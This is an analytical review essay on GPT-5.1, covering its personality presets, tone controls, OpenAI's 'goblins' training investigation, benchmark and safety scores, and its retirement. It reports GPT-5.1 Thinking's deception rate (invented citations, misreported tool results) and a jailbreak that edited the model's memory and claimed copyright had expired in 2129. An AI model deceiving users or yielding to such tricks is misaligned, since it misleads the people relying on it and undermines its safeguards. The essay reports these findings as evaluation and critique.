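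Mowshowitz's first thought was "cool, finally", but his second was that the em dash was a visible watermark and nobody should remove it. He wondered, half-jokingly, whether the law should require it. The dash was never a very reliable sign of AI writing. Llama's chat models produced none, while the eight published human essays in Freeburg's comparison ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words. It has since become less useful, because GPT-5.4 used only 0.75 per 1,000 words without any ban, well below the human average of 3.23. A reader who relies on it would now be more likely to suspect the human writer.

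### The tone controls

OpenAI also said in November that it was testing controls for how concise, warm and easy to scan ChatGPT's answers were, and how many emoji they included. Mowshowitz loved the idea. He wanted "dials for various things" and assumed OpenAI could make them work through system instructions.

The controls reached users on 19 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. They cover warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, and each can be set to More, Default or Less. TechRadar, in *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, was disappointed that they weren't real sliders. OpenAI had mentioned concision in November but did not give it a separate control. Mowshowitz's guess about the mechanism was probably right, since The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT gets tone controls* that the controls likely work as an extension of custom instructions.

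The warmth control is the most relevant to his complaints. OpenAI explains in its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* that less warmth should make the tone more neutral without changing an answer's length or completeness. In its example of job interview advice, the warmer answer opens with "You've got this", while the less warm one simply lists what to prepare. A user who disliked the reply about spilled coffee could reasonably try the lower setting. But OpenAI offers no control for praise or agreement, and a model can still endorse a bad plan in a neutral tone.

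In July 2026, when GPT-5.1 was no longer available in ChatGPT, OpenAI also raised the limit on custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 characters to 5,000.

### The goblins

OpenAI's April 2026 investigation, *Where the goblins came from*, complicates Mowshowitz's idea of presets as templates. It explains why OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

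OpenAI first noticed this in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell from these percentages how often an ordinary user saw the word "goblin". The company wasn't especially alarmed at the time.

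With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT mentioned the creatures more often, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that the mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen the Nerdy preset. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference.

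The rest came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The score that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

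OpenAI had applied that score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why other users were seeing goblins. It tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The likely reason is that a habit rewarded in one setting spreads to others. The habit can also reinforce itself, because OpenAI reuses some of a model's answers as examples in later training. When the company searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

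OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on 17 March 2026. In the release notes, it said this was "to simplify options and improve response quality" and didn't mention goblins. OpenAI also removed the faulty score and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy's removal. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction banning talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder printed the instruction in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

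OpenAI wrote a prompt for the Nerdy preset and also trained its models to adopt that style. Some effects of the training reached people who had never opened the presets menu, so someone who wrote their own instructions instead, as Mowshowitz recommends, could still get Nerdy's references to goblins. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained its models for the other seven presets in the same way, or exactly when it began rewarding Nerdy's style, so it's unclear how much this training shaped GPT-5.1's own style.

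The case is also a partial answer to Gwern, though it involves a different tic. The instruction in Codex was the kind of patch he suspected. OpenAI needed it because the real fix, to the scores and the training data, came too late for GPT-5.5.

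## Ability, safety and the verdict against GPT-5

Mowshowitz was not convinced that GPT-5.1 was more capable than GPT-5. Some of the people he quoted called it a big upgrade, but he wrote, "I'm not seeing it."

### OpenAI's test scores

The scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), which appeared the day after the launch. Both models ran at high reasoning effort:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Change in points |
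| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 72.8% | 76.3% | +3.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 85.7% | 88.1% | +2.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 94.6% | 94.0% | −0.6 |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics, using Python | 26.3% | 26.7% | +0.4 |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions about images | 84.2% | 85.4% | +1.2 |
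| Tau2-bench Airline | Handle simulated airline customers | 62.6% | 67.0% | +4.4 |
| Tau2-bench Telecom | Handle simulated telecom customers | 96.7% | 95.6% | −1.1 |
| Tau2-bench Retail | Handle simulated shop customers | 81.1% | 77.9% | −3.2 |
| BrowseComp Long Context 128k | Find answers in very long texts | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |

Mowshowitz thought it fair to call everything except SWE-bench "a wash", even assuming OpenAI hadn't picked the tests that suited it. The other eight scores support this view, since four rose, three fell and one stayed the same, for an average gain of 0.4 points. The biggest rise was in airline customer service, but a fall in retail customer service cancels most of it, and there is no obvious reason for a model to get better at one and worse at the other. GPT-5.1 also scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on the telecom test, even though OpenAI gave it a short, generally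 helpful prompt. The Decoder took much the same view in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*, calling the release a fine-tuning update.

Mowshowitz estimated the SWE-bench gain at about half what a user would get by raising the thinking effort one level. By his account, OpenAI had little else to cite when Reddit users asked why GPT-5.1 was smarter. The model's knowledge cutoff was still September 2024.

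Even the SWE-bench gain now looks doubtful. The benchmark gives a model a problem report and the code, then runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an older model often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had serious faults. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem report. A model that hadn't seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%.

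However, models had already seen some of the answers. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce some fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI didn't report testing GPT-5.1 this way. We can't tell how many of the 17 or 18 problems in the 3.5-point gain GPT-5.1 solved through better programming. If anything, Mowshowitz was too generous in treating SWE-bench as an exception.

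### Thinking time

OpenAI had made Thinking faster on easy tasks and slower on hard ones, a change that can make a model more useful even if it doesn't raise test scores. As an example of an easy task, OpenAI showed developers a request for the command that lists installed packages in npm, a tool for managing JavaScript code. GPT-5 took about 10 seconds and GPT-5.1 about 2. GPT-5.1's visible answer was longer, so it was faster because it thought less. Developers could also turn reasoning off altogether.

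Mowshowitz's condition was that the model judge difficulty well. If it mistakes a hard question for an easy one, the user gets a fast wrong answer, and the opposite error wastes the user's time. Elanor Berger, whom he quoted, thought OpenAI had got this right and called the better regulation of effort "the big thing" in the release. Flavio Adamo, who had early access, liked that Thinking stayed quick on easy questions.

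Others found that the extra time didn't help. Diego Basch gave GPT-5.1 a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, and it thought for seven minutes and failed, as the previous model had. A user called V_urb had relied on GPT-5 to write stock research reports, but GPT-5.1 got stuck on trivial calculations, ran out of tool calls and produced no report. V_urb later found the same fault in GPT-5.2. In both cases the model seems to have identified the task as hard but used its time badly, a problem that Mowshowitz's condition doesn't cover.

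### Jargon

Mowshowitz considered Thinking's reduced jargon a downgrade in general, and his main evidence was OpenAI's pair of answers about BABIP and wRC+. He argued that jargon does little harm when the reader can ask the chatbot what a word means. He also valued GPT-5 for being different from its rivals, because users with access to several models benefit when each has different strengths. He thought GPT-5.1 was more like Claude and Gemini.

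The two baseball answers don't have quite the same content, although Mowshowitz said they did. GPT-5's answer includes a warning that wRC+ ignores defence and baserunning, so it doesn't measure a player's whole value. OpenAI's sample from GPT-5.1 has no such warning, although it is longer and has more detail on how fans use the numbers. It also uses "HBP" (hit by pitch) without explaining it. The warning is a better argument for GPT-5's answer than the one Mowshowitz gave, because a newcomer can ask about an unfamiliar abbreviation but is unlikely to ask about a limitation that nobody has mentioned.

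Two of his readers had similar complaints. Loweren enjoyed GPT-5.1's conversation but said it "dumbs down" explanations far too much. A user called OxO- felt OpenAI had replaced an educated colleague with a friend who talks in snippets of advertising copy.

### Coding, writing and verbosity

Reports on coding were mildly positive. Alex Finn thought the release was a big upgrade overall but found it only "marginally better at coding". Medo42 ran a standard coding task and scored GPT-5.1 slightly above GPT-5, and TC_Poole saw fewer mistakes. Adamo was happy with how it restructured some code, but found it slightly slower in Codex and less willing to take the initiative. Adamo also found that it needed more precise instructions but did well with them, which fits a model whose clearest improvement was in following instructions. Girl Lich found it worse at understanding text and much quicker to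 lose track of its work.

Opinions of GPT-5.1's writing depended on what people compared it with. Roon said OpenAI had fixed some of GPT-5's worst instincts, including its overwrought metaphors, and several users agreed that the prose was better than GPT-5's. Berger gave GPT-5.1 the same complex writing prompt she had given Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and thought it was far behind both. A user called lumps liked it for technical writing but found its stories formulaic. Jan Boon said it was good at picking out what mattered but often put messages to the user inside the documents it was drafting. Colin suspected that OpenAI had replaced one set of clichés with a less obvious one, but admitted having no proof.

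Mowshowitz noticed the verbosity himself. Partridge had to rewrite project instructions because the replies had become so much longer without adding anything, while Dipanshu Gupta found that GPT-5.1 got straight to the point. Mowshowitz plausibly attributes the disagreement to custom instructions and memory overriding the defaults, but people may also have been using different models. In OpenAI's own samples, GPT-5.1 Thinking's answer about baseball is longer than GPT-5's, but GPT-5.1 Instant's answer about stress is shorter. One user who complained of much greater verbosity meant Thinking specifically.

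OpenAI's developer post also included praise from coding companies, but Mowshowitz distrusted it. In one quotation he singled out, Denis Shiryaev of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said that GPT-5.1 "isn't just another LLM" and that it "writes like you, codes like you". Mowshowitz thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that a human had meaningfully written this, and guessed that at best Shiryaev had listed some things he liked and asked GPT-5.1 for a blurb. The quotation made Mowshowitz wonder how real the other endorsements were.

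The wording reads like a chatbot's, but that doesn't prove a chatbot wrote it, and someone can honestly hold an opinion that one phrased for them. A conflict of interest is a stronger reason to doubt the endorsements. OpenAI wrote that it had worked closely with Augment Code, Cognition, Factory and Warp to improve the model's coding, and all four are among the six companies whose impressions it listed. Most of the endorsements also lack numbers. Cline reported a 7% improvement on its own test of code editing, but OpenAI didn't explain how the test worked.

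### What the safety scores measure

OpenAI's system card addendum for GPT-5.1 reports a "not_unsafe" score for each kind of risk. The score is the share of a model's test replies that an automated grader judges not to break the company's rules, so 0.9 means that one reply in ten failed. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and many are very long conversations in which an earlier model has already misbehaved. The failure rates are therefore far higher than in ordinary use.

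The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 Instant, from August and October 2025. The failure rates here are one minus the score:

| Model | Mental health score | Failed | Emotional reliance score | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 0.251 | 74.9% | 0.688 | 31.2% |
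| GPT-5 Instant, October | 0.944 | 5.6% | 0.986 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 11.7% | 0.945 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 53.4% | 0.812 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 31.6% | 0.785 | 21.5% |

Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI reported a regression on both the mental health and emotional reliance tests, though GPT-5.1 was still well ahead of the August model. He is right about Instant. OpenAI called its declines slight, and the scores did fall only slightly, but the failure rate doubled from October on mental health and roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance. He is only half right about Thinking, which got a little worse on emotional reliance but much better on mental health. Thinking still failed the mental health test nearly three times as often as Instant, which makes OpenAI's October decision to send users in acute distress to Instant look sensible.

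These numbers are reported to three decimal places but aren't that exact. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test conversations or any margins of error. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two weeks earlier, gave the same August model a score of 0.507 on emotional reliance instead of 0.688. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, so comparisons are safest within a single document.

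OpenAI also measured how often GPT-5.1 gave bad replies to real users in early trials, where some people got the new model and others the old one. Such replies are so rare that most of the results were uncertain:

| Live measurement | GPT-5.1 Instant against October's GPT-5 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking against GPT-5 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
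| Emotional reliance | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

OpenAI reported only one result with high confidence, an improvement on a measure where Thinking had done worse in the difficult tests. Both findings can be true, because a model may improve in ordinary chats and still do worse in a long conversation that has already gone wrong. Only Instant's decline on emotional reliance shows up in both kinds of measurement. This decline is the best support for Mowshowitz's summary, and Instant was the model most people used.

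The Decoder suggested that the friendlier tone might have made GPT-5.1 less strict. This is possible for Instant, but OpenAI didn't draw that connection in the card. Thinking improved on mental health even though OpenAI had made it warmer too, but its failure rate rose from 18.5% to 25.3% on harassment and from 4.7% to 9.9% on sexual content involving minors.

Instant's failure rate against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules, fell from 15% to 2.4%, though that test can't measure resistance to new ones. Soon after the release, Pliny the Liberator still got GPT-5.1 to produce a poison recipe, malware and copyrighted lyrics. He edited ChatGPT's memory and, for the copyrighted material, told the model that the year was 2129 and the copyright had expired.

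### The short system card

The addendum is four pages long and mostly refers readers to the GPT-5 report. OpenAI kept treating the model as high-risk in biology and chemistry, with the same safeguards, and judged that it had no plausible chance of reaching high risk in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz found the brevity disappointing but understandable if OpenAI could be very confident that the model was only marginally more capable.

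He worried more that if calling a model "5.1" creates demand for an expensive safety report, a company might call the next model "5.0-Nov8" to avoid writing one. The October update shows that the concern was reasonable. It changed GPT-5 Instant's behaviour in sensitive conversations far more than GPT-5.1 did, but OpenAI kept the name GPT-5 and published the safety scores 24 days after deployment. The update improved the model's behaviour, though OpenAI could release one that worsens it in the same way. In its launch post for GPT-5.1, the company said future upgrades within the GPT-5 generation would follow the same numbering pattern, and it later released GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4.

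A new version number didn't guarantee a thorough report, however. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, gave GPT-5.1 Thinking's deception rate in real ChatGPT traffic as 7.7%. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by inventing a citation, lying about what a tool returned or sounding more certain than the reasoning justified. It used automated monitors to detect this in the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2's rate was 1.6%, which OpenAI described as slightly lower than GPT-5's, so GPT-5.1 Thinking was probably several times as deceptive as GPT-5, the model it replaced.

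The November addendum has no deception figures, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had them by then. Deception may be the most serious way in which GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, but Mowshowitz couldn't have known about it when he wrote his review. His review of GPT-5.2 noted that deception in real traffic had fallen but didn't mention that GPT-5.1 had apparently raised it.

GPT-5.2 also reversed some of the regressions in sensitive conversations. On mental health, OpenAI reported failure rates of 0.5% for Instant and 8.5% for Thinking. Thinking's failure rate on emotional reliance fell to 4.5%, but Instant's rose slightly, to 6.2%.

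### The verdict and what came after

Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5.1 was an incremental upgrade in several ways, especially in how it handled custom instructions, "but no more than that". He saw its personality as an attempt to reconcile GPT-4o with GPT-5, and as a downgrade for users like him, though the better handling of custom instructions partly made up for this. He expected to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 as his main model while he waited for Gemini 3 and, in theory, Grok 4.1. GPT-5 hadn't been his main model either, so this choice is better evidence of how GPT-5.1 compared with Claude than of how it compared with GPT-5.

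Mowshowitz soon had another Claude model as his new favourite. In *Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model available*, he wrote that it should "absolutely be your daily driver". His December review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, recommended GPT-5.2 for hard problems and coding, and Opus 4.5 for most other questions.

Some users preferred GPT-5.1 to its successor, GPT-5.2. Ryan Pream told Mowshowitz that GPT-5.1 was much better for brainstorming, and Elly James went back to GPT-5.1 Thinking for general questions because GPT-5.2 was so slow. A user called Nostream described GPT-5.1's personality as a step in the right direction, though it sometimes tried too hard, for example with slang. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, roughly ranked models by how well they avoided sycophancy, placing GPT-5.1 level with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, below GPT-5.2 and well above the GPT-4o of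 April 2025. This is one person's impression, but it counts against Mowshowitz's fear that GPT-4o had returned, and it puts GPT-5.1 level with the model he preferred to it.

Sam Altman later conceded some of the criticism of the GPT-5 series. At a developer event, he said OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing by putting coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. On 7 March 2026, he called the new GPT-5.4 his favourite model to talk to and added, "We have missed the mark on model personality for awhile". He didn't name GPT-5.1 or say what had been wrong. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says GPT-5.4 is his 'favorite model to talk to'* noted that users had called these models robotic and flat as well as too sycophantic. Altman's admission supports Mowshowitz's view that the personality was a problem, but it equally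 supports the complaint that GPT-5.1 was too cold.

Mowshowitz liked GPT-5.4 much more. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026), he said it put OpenAI "back in the game", and he began using it alongside Claude Opus 4.6 for anything longer than a quick question. He noticed little personality in it and got more joy from Claude. But it pushed back strongly, sometimes wrongly, he thought, and he preferred that to a model that agreed without being convinced.

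Some of the users he quoted thought the new model resembled GPT-5.1. One, antra, said it felt "a lot like 5.1 grown up", and another rated its personality as equal to GPT-5.1's or slightly worse. OpenAI withdrew the Instant, Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four days after Altman's post and just under four months after the launch. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations moved to GPT-5.3 Instant or to the Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.4, while developers could still use GPT-5.1 through the API. OpenAI had removed GPT-5 Instant and Thinking from ChatGPT on 13 February, so GPT-5.1 remained there less than a month longer than the models it replaced.
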